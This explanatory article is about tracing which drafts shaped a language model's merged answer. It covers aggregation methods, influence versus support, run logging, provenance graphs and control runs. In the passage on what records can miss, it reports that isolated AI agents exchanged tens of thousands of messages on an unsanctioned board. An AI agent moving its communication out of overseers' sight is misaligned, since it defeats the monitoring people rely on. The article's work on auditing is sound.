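# Tracing which drafts shaped a language model's final answer

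## How drafts become a final answer, and what it means for one to shape it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. In its simplest use, it takes a question and writes an answer. In many AI systems now, one or more models first write several intermediate texts, called drafts, and a further model call reads them and writes the answer the user gets. A draft may be a full attempt at the question, a report from one of several cooperating programs, or a stretch of a model's own reasoning. The call that writes the final answer is the synthesizer, though many papers call it the aggregator. Tracing means finding out which drafts each part of the final answer depended on.

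The user normally sees none of the drafts. Suppose one of them contains an invented sales figure, and the final answer repeats it in different words. Anyone checking the answer will want to know which draft the figure came from and whether anything else came from that draft. They can seldom tell from the answer itself, because well-merged text reads as if one author wrote it in one sitting.

A token is a word or part of a word. The model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one. The context is the text the model works from, which for a synthesizer means its instructions, the question and the drafts. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.36. These products become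 tiny for long passages, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the passage's log-probability (here −0.11 − 0.69 − 0.22, or about −1.02). Attention is the mechanism that gives each earlier token a weight when the model computes the next one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to those weights.

### Four ways of merging drafts

In the simplest arrangement, one model makes several attempts and a final call merges them. In *HeavySkill*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models attempt competition mathematics problems eight or sixteen times independently. Their program pruned the attempts to fit the model's length limit, shuffled them so that position in the prompt would not bias the outcome, and passed them to the final call. In that call, the model was told to assess each attempt critically, whatever the majority answer was, and to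 derive a new answer if all the attempts looked wrong. It was also told not to describe the comparison in its answer. On a hard problem set called BeyondAIME, single attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking were right 70.1% of the time, a majority vote over sixteen attempts 73.0%, and merged answers 82.5%. At least one of the sixteen attempts was right on 91.0% of the problems, so the merged score could in principle come entirely from choosing well among the attempts.

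An older arrangement, mixture-of-agents, puts different models in layers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. For example, six models might each answer a request for a weekend plan in San Francisco. The same six then read all of those answers and write new ones, and a single model merges the second batch into the final plan. Using only openly available models, this method reached 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which an automated judge compares responses with GPT-4's. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.5%. Those scores are now dated, and so to some extent is the practice of mixing different models. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the six models with six samples from the strongest of them and scored 65.7% on the same benchmark, against 59.1% for the mixture. They found that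 merging usually worked best with drafts of high quality and relatively low diversity. This makes tracing harder, because similar drafts are harder to tell apart as sources.

Merging can be repeated over several rounds. In recursive self-aggregation (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*), a program keeps a population of N drafts and merges random groups of K of them over T rounds, typically with N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10. With these settings, a model first writes sixteen solutions to a problem. For each of the sixteen places in the next population, the program draws four solutions at random, and the model reads them together with the problem and writes an improved one. The new population then replaces the old one for the next round. After the last round, the program picks one solution at random as the answer. On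 the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, this method raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, from 43.9% to 73.2%, compared with 56.5% after a single merging pass.

Under this scheme, a solution in the second population descends from four of the sixteen original drafts. One in the third descends from about eleven on average, since the chance that a given original is missing from the ancestry of all four parents is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. A few rounds later, nearly every original is an ancestor of every solution, so ancestry is not much help in finding out which drafts mattered.

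A lead agent instead divides the question among sub-agents. An agent here is a model that runs in a loop and uses tools such as web search. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives the example of a request for all board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, which the lead agent split into tasks for sub-agents. Each sub-agent searches separately and returns condensed findings, and the lead agent writes a report from them. A separate citation agent then goes through the report and the documents to identify places for citations. Ideally each sub-agent covers a different part of the question, so that a statement about one company's board could plausibly have come from only one draft. In practice the division can fail. In one early run, a sub-agent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work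 on the supply chains of 2025.

Drafts also occur inside a single model's output. Reasoning models explore several paths before an answer stage, where they settle on a result, often with additional reasoning. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) calls this exploration a thinking draft.

### Three routes to one answer

A synthesizer might correctly answer that 14 × 6 + 9 × 7 = 147. One possible explanation is *selection*, in which a draft already gave 147 and the synthesizer repeated it.

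Another is *recombination*. No draft gave 147. One had 84 + 56 = 140, with only the first product right, and another had 74 + 63 = 137, with only the second right. The synthesizer added the 84 from one to the 63 from the other. The remaining possibility is a *fresh solve*, in which the synthesizer has the same two wrong drafts in its context but redoes the multiplication without using them.

A synthesizer can produce the same output, such as 84 + 63 = 147, whether it recombines parts of the drafts or solves the problem afresh. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) illustrates the three routes with the toy question 6 × 7 and points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. Close reading of the answer cannot distinguish them either. A fresh solve is easiest to mistake for recombination when every draft is wrong. Selection cannot produce a right answer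 in that case, so a right answer looks like proof of recombination, even though the synthesizer may have solved the problem again. Whether drafts help overall is a separate question that requires a control run without them.

Models can recombine parts of different drafts. Farmanfarmaian constructed problems whose answer is X + Y, with one draft supplying X, another supplying Y, and both ending in a wrong total. The synthesizer, again Qwen3-4B, solved 76.7% of these. It solved none when it was given only the drafts' final answers or no drafts at all. This shows that a small model can do one very simple kind of recombination when it has no other way to reach the answer. How often models combine drafts this way on ordinary problems remains open, because a model that can multiply 14 by 6 can get 84 without taking it from a draft.

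Other evidence on the routes is only suggestive. In the mixture-of-agents experiments, Wang and colleagues compared merging with a version in which a model merely chose one of the drafts. Merging did clearly better, so they inferred that the synthesizer does not simply select. That seems right, but the synthesizer could still be solving the problem afresh, and a model may also be worse at choosing when told to choose than when told to write. Results from recursive self-aggregation seem more consistent with selection. Venkatraman and colleagues tracked how often at least one solution in the population was correct. If merging regularly produced right answers where no draft had one, that share should rise from round to round. It stayed roughly level on mathematics problems and fell by 6 to 8% on programming problems, while the average solution kept improving. Gains and losses could be cancelling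 out, but the pattern looks more like right answers spreading through the population than like new ones arising in it.

The instructions also influence which route the model takes. The *HeavySkill* prompt lets the model solve the problem afresh when the drafts all look wrong. A prompt printed in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), a paper about dividing credit, is labelled "merge-leaning" in its own text and permits only information that the drafts explicitly state, apart from minimal connecting words. Adding a fact that appears in no draft would violate this prompt but may be intended behaviour under the *HeavySkill* prompt. Neither prompt guarantees that the model will follow it. Banning new facts also doesn't keep the output close to any one draft. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) notes that its system, which merges answers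 from three different models under fixed instructions, can produce a result that differs from every input.

A final answer can draw on different drafts in different ways. Venkatraman and colleagues give an example in which four drafts try to find the sum of all divisors of 9! that end in the digit 1, which is 1 + 21 + 81 = 103. The merged solution first computes 9!, in language closest to the first draft. It then finds the prime factors with Legendre's formula, which only the second draft mentions by name. Next it rules out even divisors, since no even number ends in 1, and only the fourth draft notes that this shortens the search. Finally it lists the ten remaining divisors in a table, which none of the drafts contained.

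This is about as clear an example of recombination as the literature offers, but the only evidence for it is that the final answer resembles the drafts. Legendre's formula is textbook material, so a model that uses it after reading a draft that mentions it may have taken it from the draft or might have used it anyway. Nobody reran the merge without the second draft to check.

### Influence and support

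The doubt about Legendre's formula arises because "the draft shaped the answer" can mean two things. A draft *influenced* a statement if changing or removing the draft changes how likely the synthesizer is to make that statement. In symbols, with Q for the question, D for the set of drafts and d for the draft at issue, d influenced the statement s if

p(s | Q, D) ≠ p(s | Q, D without d).

A draft *supports* a statement if the statement follows from what the draft contains, whether or not the synthesizer used the draft. Checking for support means comparing the two texts and involves no probabilities.

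Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, drew this distinction because two research communities were using the word "attribution" for different things. *Corroborative* attribution identifies sources that support a statement. They list three tests for it, from strictest to loosest: the source contains the statement word for word, the statement faithfully paraphrases something in the source, or the statement logically follows from the source. The same sources would support the statement whichever model produced it. *Contributive* attribution identifies sources that influenced a particular model's output, judged by what that model would have produced without them. Worledge and colleagues had training data in mind, so their comparison was with a model trained without the document. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues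 (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied the idea to the context, where the comparison takes far less compute because the same model can be run again with a passage left out of the prompt. They score context passages by their effect on a response and call this *context attribution*, which is the form of the idea that applies to drafts.

A draft can easily influence an answer without supporting it. Suppose a draft reports that a company's revenue rose from 10 to 12 million, and the synthesizer writes that revenue rose by 12 million. Nothing in the drafts supports this sentence, but it would very likely disappear if the draft were removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the case of a misread fact to argue for contributive methods, because a search for influential passages would find the one that was misread, while a search for supporting passages would find nothing. Similarly, Wang, Zhang and colleagues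 (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of record-keeping for AI agents, that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing.

A draft can support an answer without influencing it. If a draft gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres and the final answer does too, the draft supports the answer, but the synthesizer very probably learned the figure in training and would have given it without the draft. A citation to the draft would correctly point to evidence for the figure but mislead readers about where the sentence came from. The survey by Wang and colleagues makes the same point about agents, that a model may cite a passage it did not use. This can happen even when a system works as intended. Anthropic's citation agent attaches citations to a report that already exists, so it can find a passage that fits a sentence without establishing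 that the sentence came from there.

A draft can also support a false claim. If a draft contains an invented figure and the answer repeats it, the draft supports the answer in the sense above. Finding the error requires checking the draft against outside sources, not just checking whether it supports the answer.

A draft can influence the final answer's wording, a decision made in reaching it, or the facts it contains. In the divisor problem, every draft began by calculating 9!, so the number 362,880 would probably still appear if any one draft were removed. The first draft seems to have contributed wording. The fourth seems to have affected the decision to leave even numbers out of the search, and through it everything that followed. Neither case involves a fact that only one draft could supply, such as an invented sales figure, which is what people usually have in mind when they ask where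 something came from. These differences also affect how to interpret published evidence. Wang and colleagues reported that mixture-of-agents output resembled the better drafts more than the worse ones, but they measured this by counting shared runs of words, and the synthesizer could have shared a draft's wording while already knowing every fact in it.

The survey of agent records distinguishes *derivation*, where one text is a transformation of another, such as a paraphrase, from *dependence*, where an outcome would have been different without some input. A decision can depend on a draft even if none of the draft's content appears in the answer.

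The oddest case is a draft that matters because the synthesizer rejected it. When drafts disagree and the synthesizer cannot resolve the disagreement from the drafts themselves, the merge-leaning prompt requires it to omit the claim or mark it as uncertain. Suppose three drafts state that a medicine is safe in pregnancy and a fourth states that it is not. A synthesizer that follows the instruction may leave the subject out. The fourth draft has then caused the omission, but tracing that starts from the sentences of the final answer will miss this draft because no sentence resembles it. In a milder case, an obvious slip in a draft leads the synthesizer to redo a calculation it would otherwise have copied. That draft influences the answer, perhaps for the better, without supporting it.

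### What a tracer has to fix first

"Which drafts shaped this answer?" has no definite reply until someone has fixed three things.

One choice is how to divide the drafts into sources. Whole drafts are the obvious unit and need the least computation, because four drafts require only four removals if they are removed one at a time. But if a four-page report turns out to matter, a checker still has four pages to read. Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow a source to be anything from a document down to a word, and mostly work with sentences. Four drafts of fifty sentences each make two hundred sources, and sentences are not independent of their surroundings. If a step is removed from a proof, the next step may restate it. Farmanfarmaian ran into this problem when masking the wrong final answers attached to drafts, because the same value could still appear earlier in the draft's reasoning, which was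 not masked. For many purposes a claim is a more natural unit than a sentence, because it covers every place where a draft makes the same assertion, but someone then has to decide which passages make it.

One must also choose whether to trace the whole answer, a sentence or a single claim. Worledge and colleagues allow a unit as small as a clause, since one sentence may combine facts from different sources. A clause such as "it fell to 4% the year after" needs its subject and date filled in before anyone can check it against a draft.

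Scoring only part of an answer can also hide a draft's influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score a selected statement by its probability given the context and the part of the response that comes before it. Suppose an answer reads, "The bridge opened in 1931. It is therefore older than the tunnel," and only the third draft had the bridge's date. Removing that draft makes the first sentence improbable but hardly changes the probability of the second, because the first sentence still supplies the date. Judged by its own score, the second sentence seems not to depend on the third draft, although the synthesizer would probably have written neither sentence without that draft.

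The remaining choice is what to compare the actual run against. The draft can be removed so that the rest of the prompt closes up, replaced with a placeholder that keeps the prompt's layout, or replaced with an altered version. These comparisons can give different impressions of the draft's effect. In the masking test just mentioned, which used only sets of drafts that were all wrong, hiding the displayed answers produced no measurable improvement in accuracy. When Farmanfarmaian replaced them with other wrong values, the synthesizer became about 7 percentage points more likely to output the planted value. The masking test also counted correct answers, while the replacement test counted planted ones. Someone who had run only the masking test could easily have concluded that the displayed answers had no effect.

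There are also two ways to measure how removing a draft changes the answer. One is to keep the original answer fixed and measure the change in its probability. If a sentence has probability 0.8 with the draft and 0.2 without it, its log-probability drops by about 1.39. In one analysis, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the response's probability by a factor of at least two. This draft would count, since the factor here is four. The other way is to let the model write a new answer and compare meanings. Worledge and colleagues give an example about the moon. If the answer without the source is "3,475,000 meters", only the units have changed, so the source did not contribute. If it is "At least 3,000 kilometers", the original claim no longer follows, so the source did contribute. A score based on exact words could treat the change of units as a large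 effect. However, the synthesizer samples its tokens at random, so two runs on identical drafts can differ, and a single rerun with a different answer is weak evidence that the removed draft mattered.

The comparison also has to specify what happens to the other drafts. If two drafts contain the same sales figure, removing either one alone may leave the answer unchanged, so neither will appear to have had any influence. But removing both makes the figure disappear from the answer.

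## Recording the run so that it can be traced

All of these comparisons start from the original run. To remove one draft and hold everything else fixed, you need the other drafts, in the form and order the synthesizer received them, and access to the same model. An application that shows its user only a final answer has no reason to keep any of this, and the drafts can't be recovered later because a new run will produce different ones.

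### What to save

The record should include every draft in full, even those the program trimmed or dropped before the merge, and the exact prompt the synthesizer received. The drafts alone may not be enough to reconstruct that prompt. The program in *HeavySkill*, for instance, prunes and shuffles the attempts before the final call, so a folder of sixteen attempts would not show which parts reached the synthesizer or in what order.

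The prompt also contains text other than the drafts, and this text can influence the answer. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six models the same questions about the 2026 US midterm elections and the same search results, and varied only a short note about the user, of the sort a chatbot's memory feature might store. Over 3,000 trials, a note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. Someone who had saved only the search results could not have traced this change to the note. A synthesizer's instructions, or a stored note about its user, could bias it towards one draft in the same way.

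Hagar's software, TRACE, therefore saves the complete context before each model call, along with the request it sends to the company running the model. Keeping both is sensible because TRACE reformats the context for each company's service, and only the request leaves the machine. TRACE also stores two model names for each run, the one the researcher asked for and the one the company reported back. A company can change a model without changing its name.

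Sampling settings control how the model draws its tokens, such as how often it picks an unlikely one. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends saving both the settings the user requested and those the program actually sent. It warns that a seed, the number that starts the random draws, does not guarantee that a remote service will repeat its output exactly. Sampling again with the saved settings may therefore produce a different answer, which is why TRACE repeats each run.

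If the synthesizer can search the web while merging, the record must include what the searches returned. *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes a live rerun, in which the model searches again and may get different results, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter supplies stored results. A controlled replay also needs a rule for searches that have no stored result, because the model may search for something else when a draft is removed. A synthesizer that only reads and writes is much easier to replay, since the whole merge is one prompt and one call.

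The last item to record is any text written between the drafts and the answer. Anthropic's sub-agents, for example, return condensed findings to the lead agent. A sub-agent's longer notes can affect the lead agent's report only through the condensed version, so a checker needs both the notes and the condensed version to see what the sub-agent left out.

### A saved state between drafts and answer

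Standard Council, the system in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, deliberately puts an intermediate text between the drafts and the answer. Three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5) first answer a research question independently. A call to xAI's model Grok 4.6, the analyst, then takes the three drafts, labeled A, B and C, and writes notes called the analyst state. The notes cover what the question requires, what each draft claims, where the drafts agree and disagree, their calculations and named sources, and an outline for the answer. A separate Grok 4.6 call, the writer, receives the question and the notes but not the drafts. The program saves the notes before the writer starts. The notes average 7,150 words, compared with 4,746 for the final answers.

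In this arrangement, the drafts reach the writer only through the notes. If a detail appears in the answer but not in the notes, it cannot have come from a draft, so the writer must have supplied it. If a detail from a draft is missing from the answer, a checker can see from the notes whether it was lost in the analyst's step or the writer's.

The study used all 100 tasks in DRACO, a benchmark of research questions with detailed marking criteria for each question. None of the models could search. A different model, DeepSeek Flash, marked every answer from 0 to 4 on each criterion without being told which system had written it. Standard Council averaged 70.98 points, against 64.81 for GPT, 62.65 for Gemini and 70.52 for Claude. Its 0.47-point lead over Claude is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.69 to 1.61). Picking the best of the three drafts for each task with hindsight would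 have scored 72.35. Grok 4.6 scored 50.19 when it answered without drafts.

The more interesting result for tracing is which points were kept in the merge. The study counted a criterion as covered if the answer got at least 3 of the 4 marks, and grouped the criteria by how many drafts had covered them. It did the same for direct fusion, in which a single Grok 4.6 call reads the three drafts and writes the answer with no notes in between.

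| Drafts that covered the criterion | Number of criteria | Standard Council | 95% interval | Direct fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 98.5–99.6% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 82.6–88.8% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 45.6–56.5% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 1.4–3.3% | 2.4% |

About half of the points that only one draft made did not survive in the merged answer. Some of that may be noise in the marking, since a draft that barely earned a 3 can drop to a 2 when merged without losing much. But the result is nearly the same when only full marks count, where 54.9% of single-draft criteria survived.

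These losses fall on the points that would be easiest to trace, because a point found in only one draft could have come only from that draft. Of the 2,305 criteria that Standard Council's answers covered, 1,571 had been covered by three drafts and only 214, fewer than one in ten, by a single draft. So for most of what the answers got right, matching content would point to two or three drafts at once.

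The bottom row suggests that the merge rarely added anything the drafts lacked. That fits selecting and recombining drafts better than solving the questions afresh. The evidence is weak, though, because Grok's score when working alone suggests that it had little to add on these questions.

### A result that depended on a saved label

Across all 100 tasks, Standard Council beat direct fusion by 1.87 points (95% interval 0.33 to 3.48), using about three times as many output tokens for the merge. The saved model names make it doubtful that this gain came from the analyst's notes.

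xAI's service returned the label "grok-4.6-build" with every Standard Council answer. With direct fusion it returned that label on 68 tasks and plain "grok-4.6" on the other 32. On the 68 tasks where the labels matched, direct fusion was *ahead* by 1.69 points (interval 0.62 to 2.80) and won 43 tasks to Standard Council's 20. Subtracting these from the totals shows what happened on the other 32. Standard Council led there by about 9.4 points and won 29 tasks to 3. Its whole advantage came from tasks on which the two methods may have been running different models.

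The labels do not show whether the underlying model changed, and the researchers separated out the 68 tasks only afterwards. The 32 tasks might also have suited Standard Council for some other reason. But if the researchers had saved only the model name they requested, which never changed, nobody could have noticed the problem.

In the study's records, draft A was GPT's on every task, B was Gemini's and C was Claude's. If the analyst favoured draft A, the records could not show whether this was because of GPT's content or because the draft came first. The study also kept only one answer per system per task, so the records can't be used to measure how much a system's answers vary between runs.

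### Two answers followed through the notes

One of the study's traced cases, DRACO-056, asks for an analysis of New Zealand's structural-steel market. GPT's draft had a table of employment by year, and Claude's proposed substitute measures for an official series that does not exist. The analyst's notes told the writer to present GPT's table "as a triangulation range, not official", meaning an estimate pieced together from several indirect sources. The final answer gives the employment figures and calls them "a triangulation range, not a verbatim Stats NZ extract". It scored 88.1, while the drafts scored 81.7 (GPT), 67.6 (Claude) and 58.9 (Gemini). Only GPT's draft gave the opening year of the Te Kaha stadium, and the final answer included that detail and got full marks for it.

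The other, DRACO-048, concerns insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans. The merge scored 57.4 points, lower than all three drafts, which scored 57.5, 61.0 and 65.8. Two drafts had earned 3 marks for ranking the insurers. The analyst listed "Any ranking of Hiscox/Chubb as 'best' without a wording comparison" among its exclusions, and the final answer instead gives conditional advice on buying a policy, which got 1 mark for the ranking. A checker who had only the drafts and the answer could see that the ranking had disappeared, but would have to guess why. The notes record the analyst's reason, which is arguably a good one, since nobody had compared the policies.

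A second loss in the same answer has a different explanation. The analyst recommended asking insurers for anonymized details of past claims, such as how long a client waited for a lawyer, and the writer kept the list almost word for word. The answer still got only 2 marks, where the drafts had 3, 4 and 3, because the criterion required these details to be framed as case studies supplied under a confidentiality agreement. The score fell even though the content survived both steps, so a drop in coverage does not always mean that a draft's content was lost.

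In the steel case, the shared phrase leaves little doubt that the writer used the notes. The link from the notes back to draft A is less direct, because it depends on the analyst's labelling. Neither case shows what the answer would have looked like without a given draft, because nobody ran the merge with a draft left out.

### What the synthesizer was given, and what it used

The survey by Wang and colleagues provides terms for classifying such links. It represents a run as a provenance graph, a set of points joined by labelled arrows. Some points are texts, such as drafts, notes, claims and answers. Others are events, such as a model call or a search. The labels come from a list of nine relations, which apply to merged drafts roughly as follows.

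| Relation | Meaning in a merge | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The program gave the draft to the synthesizer | Read the log |
| Generate | A particular call wrote the draft or the answer | Read the log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Read the log, if the system keeps versions |
| Trigger | The draft caused a step to happen at all, such as an extra check | Read the log if the program starts the step automatically; otherwise rerun |
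| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without the draft | Rerun with the draft removed or changed, or track the flow of information |
| Derive | The answer's content is a reworking of the draft's | Compare the texts, or rely on the model's own report |
| Support | The draft's content justifies the claim | Judge the two texts |
| Contradict | Two texts cannot both be true | Judge the two texts |
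| Invalidate | Later evidence, at least as authoritative, makes a claim unusable | Judge the texts, their authority and their dates |

Trigger and Depend-on correspond to influence, and Support has the meaning given earlier. The right-hand column matters most for planning. Wang and colleagues give every link an origin, depending on whether the software logged it, someone inferred it afterwards or the model declared it. They regard declared links as the weakest. The analyst's note that a table came from draft A is a declared link, and so is any citation a model writes.

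Suppose three drafts describe a company's finances, only the second gives a sales figure, and the final answer repeats it. The log contains a Use arrow for each draft, and nothing in it distinguishes the second from the others. Someone who reads the texts can add a Support arrow from the second draft to the claim. Adding a Depend-on arrow requires running the merge again without that draft.

A log rules some drafts out, because the synthesizer cannot have read a draft that the program never gave it. In recursive self-aggregation, the log excludes twelve of the sixteen drafts for a first-round merge, but almost none a few rounds later.

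The survey also gives a procedure for reducing the full graph to a view of the evidence alone. It keeps the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive arrows and discards the rest. It then adds a "support-candidate" arrow wherever content could have passed from a text to a claim through the recorded steps but nobody has judged whether the text supports the claim. In the survey's worked example, this keeps seven of twenty arrows and adds four. One of the added arrows shows an auditor that a stored item that was later discredited may have reached the final answer.

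A log alone establishes little about which drafts shaped which claims in a merged answer. If a synthesizer reads four drafts and writes an answer containing thirty claims, the same rule adds an arrow from every draft to every claim, and all 120 arrows remain until someone starts judging them.

Wang and colleagues recommend that an organization auditing its system log each step of a run, then spend the rest of its budget on the ability to rerun steps with changes and on agreed rules for judging support. They advise against recording every token, because even a complete record of one run doesn't show what would have happened in a different one. Their advice seems right for merged answers in particular, where the step to rerun is often a single call.

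### Three gaps in existing record-keeping

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, which they found by following citations from fifteen starting points. They rated the works without an independent second rater and do not claim to have found every relevant work. They report three gaps.

Few systems keep detailed records and use them for more than one purpose. Systems that check whether claims are supported mostly compare final answers with retrieved documents, while systems that track how information flows during a run seldom check support. Checking a merged answer usually requires both, because a checker needs to find out whether a figure is false and, if so, where it entered.

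No benchmark among the 25 entries in their catalogue tests the complete chain from evidence through intermediate steps to the answer. One obstacle is that people can reasonably disagree about the correct graph for a run. If a synthesizer was given a draft it did not need, one annotator may count the draft as a dependency and another may not. A score against a single official graph would partly measure how well the annotators agreed.

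The remaining gap is protection against tampering. The descriptions of the systems Wang and colleagues reviewed do not mention signed or otherwise protected logs, so whoever runs the system could edit, shorten or reorder the record afterwards. This matters to an outside auditor, though hardly to a developer debugging their own software. Wang and colleagues suggest that signing only the structure of the graph might be enough to expose deletions and reordering without revealing the contents. A signature would not correct a mistaken Support arrow or settle what to keep. Drafts can contain private or confidential material, and deleting it may remove what an auditor needs to check.

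### What the record can miss

Some services do not show their users the drafts. xAI's *Multi Agent*, the documentation for a test version of a Grok model, describes a service in which 4 or 16 agents work on a request and a leader agent writes the answer. The user gets the leader's tool calls and final response. The service encrypts everything else, including the other agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs, and returns it only if the user turns on a setting for encrypted content. According to the page, this setting is for carrying context into later turns of a conversation, and the page describes no way to read the encrypted content. xAI charges for the tokens the hidden agents use, so a customer can see how many they used.

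A customer in this position cannot remove one draft and rerun the merge. They can ask the question again, but every agent then starts over, so all the drafts change at once. The leader's tool calls may show some of the web pages behind the answer, which helps with checking facts but does not identify the agent that contributed them.

Drafts can also pass between models in a form that people cannot read. For each token it reads or writes, a model stores two sets of numbers: keys, which help determine how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and values, which hold the information they take from it. This store is called the KV cache. In *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a synthesizer take over the caches that other copies of the model had built while writing their drafts, instead of reading the drafts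 as text. They did this partly because the usual shortcut, summarizing each draft before the merge, can lose details that the synthesizer needs.

After extra training, the method matched or beat ordinary merging on seven of nine benchmarks with the open model Qwen3-14B. On the 2025 AIME competition it scored 46.7%, against 23.3% with text. It also began its answers 2.5 to 11 times sooner, because the synthesizer did not have to reprocess the drafts. Text did slightly better on a set of web search tasks, and Liu and colleagues do not consider the method ready to replace text everywhere. But the speedup is large enough to give developers a reason to adopt it.

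The drafts still exist as text in this system, so a program can save them, but the synthesizer worked from their caches. Each draft's author computed the cache while attending to its own instructions and earlier work, so the cache can carry information that the words of the draft do not. This also makes ablation harder, because cutting a false sentence out of the cache would leave traces of it in the entries for later sentences, which the model computed while attending to the false one. Repeating the merge exactly would require the caches themselves, or each author's full context and everything else needed to recompute them.

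Other methods send only internal states, so there is no written message to save, but researchers can still measure whether the message had an effect. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer medical exam questions independently and froze their answers. Each agent then reconsidered its answer after receiving a message from one of the others. When the sender had been right and the receiver wrong, a small model, Qwen3-4B, reached the right answer 80.2% of the time after reading the sender's full reasoning as text, 69.8% after receiving internal states through a method called LatentMAS, and 6.9% with no message.

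So the unreadable message clearly influenced the receiver, and Li and colleagues could show this without translating the message into words. But showing influence does not reveal what the message contained, and a checker cannot tell whether a string of numbers supports a claim or which part of it is wrong.

Agents may also communicate through channels their developers do not know about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Even the investigators' data was missing a small fraction of the communication.

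It is hard to tell from a record alone how much is missing. Wang and colleagues suggest testing the recording software on artificial runs, in which a second program logs everything, and counting what the recording software left out.

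## Checking whether the drafts mattered at all

A log can establish which drafts the synthesizer received, but the synthesizer may still have worked from the question alone. It helps to check for this before asking which draft mattered. Even if the model would have given the same answer without drafts, some of them will probably resemble that answer, and a checker can easily mistake one of these for its source. The risk is greatest when the drafts are wrong and the final answer is right, since the model may have solved the problem from scratch.

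### Running the synthesizer without drafts

The check is a control run in which the same model gets the same question and no drafts. Farmanfarmaian added a middle condition that shows the model only the drafts' final answers. The full procedure is short:

1. Decide what to compare, such as whether the final answer is correct or whether it contains a particular claim.
2. Run the synthesizer on the question and the full drafts.
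3. Run it on the question and the drafts' final answers, leaving out their reasoning.
4. Run it on the question alone, with the same sampling settings and the same limit on output length.
5. Repeat over many questions, or many times on one question, and compare the rates.

Comparing the full-draft runs with the no-draft runs shows the net effect of supplying drafts. Comparing the full-draft runs with the answers-only runs shows what the drafts' reasoning added to their answers. Both comparisons also include the effect of changing the prompt. Farmanfarmaian's merging prompt included instructions to reuse correct reasoning, fix mistakes and "work out the correct solution yourself", while the only instruction in the no-draft prompt was to solve the problem.

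When all the drafts were wrong, the merging runs did much less working of their own than the no-draft runs, even though both had the same length limit. The merging runs read about 18,700 tokens on average and wrote 1,700, while the no-draft runs read about 200 and wrote 8,300. This weakly suggests that the merging runs were usually not solving the problem from scratch.

The control also works on a single claim. Suppose a merged report gives the year a factory opened. If 18 of 20 no-draft runs give the same year, the model did not need the drafts for it, though it may still have copied the year from one of them. If none of the 20 runs gives it, the drafts very probably supplied it. Even then, the model could still give that year in up to 14% of no-draft runs, since at that rate it would be missing from all 20 runs about one time in twenty. The control removes every draft at once, so it also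 works when two drafts contain the same fact and removing only one might not change the answer.

### A test on 472 sets of drafts

Farmanfarmaian's August 2026 study used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 60 competition problems, half from AIME 2025 and half from the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The model wrote 24 solutions to each problem, from which Farmanfarmaian built sets of four drafts with none, exactly one, or at least two correct. In 220 of the 472 sets, drawn from 55 problems, every draft was wrong. The comparison also included voting, which returns the most common answer among the drafts and needs no further model call.

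| Correct drafts out of four | Full drafts | Answers only | No drafts | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 18.6% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 53.9% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 71.0% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

The no-draft scores rise from the top row of the table to the bottom because the problems get easier. The model writes more wrong drafts on hard problems, so the top row contains more of the hard problems, and only comparisons within a row are fair.

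When all the drafts were wrong, the synthesizer still found the right answer 15.5% of the time. The same model did better without seeing the drafts, so on balance they hurt, and the 15.5% alone is not evidence of recombination. Some sets may still have helped through recombination while others misled the model, and averages can't separate the two effects. Recombination should be easiest to detect on the 24 problems that the model had failed in all 24 of its original attempts, because it was least likely to solve those afresh. On these problems, the synthesizer was right on 6 of 96 all-wrong sets with the drafts and on 4 of 96 without them.

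The constructed addition task described earlier shows that the study could have detected simple recombination. Farmanfarmaian decided in advance that a 30-point lead for full drafts would count as a pass, and the actual lead was far larger. The study might still have missed subtler kinds, such as borrowing a proof strategy.

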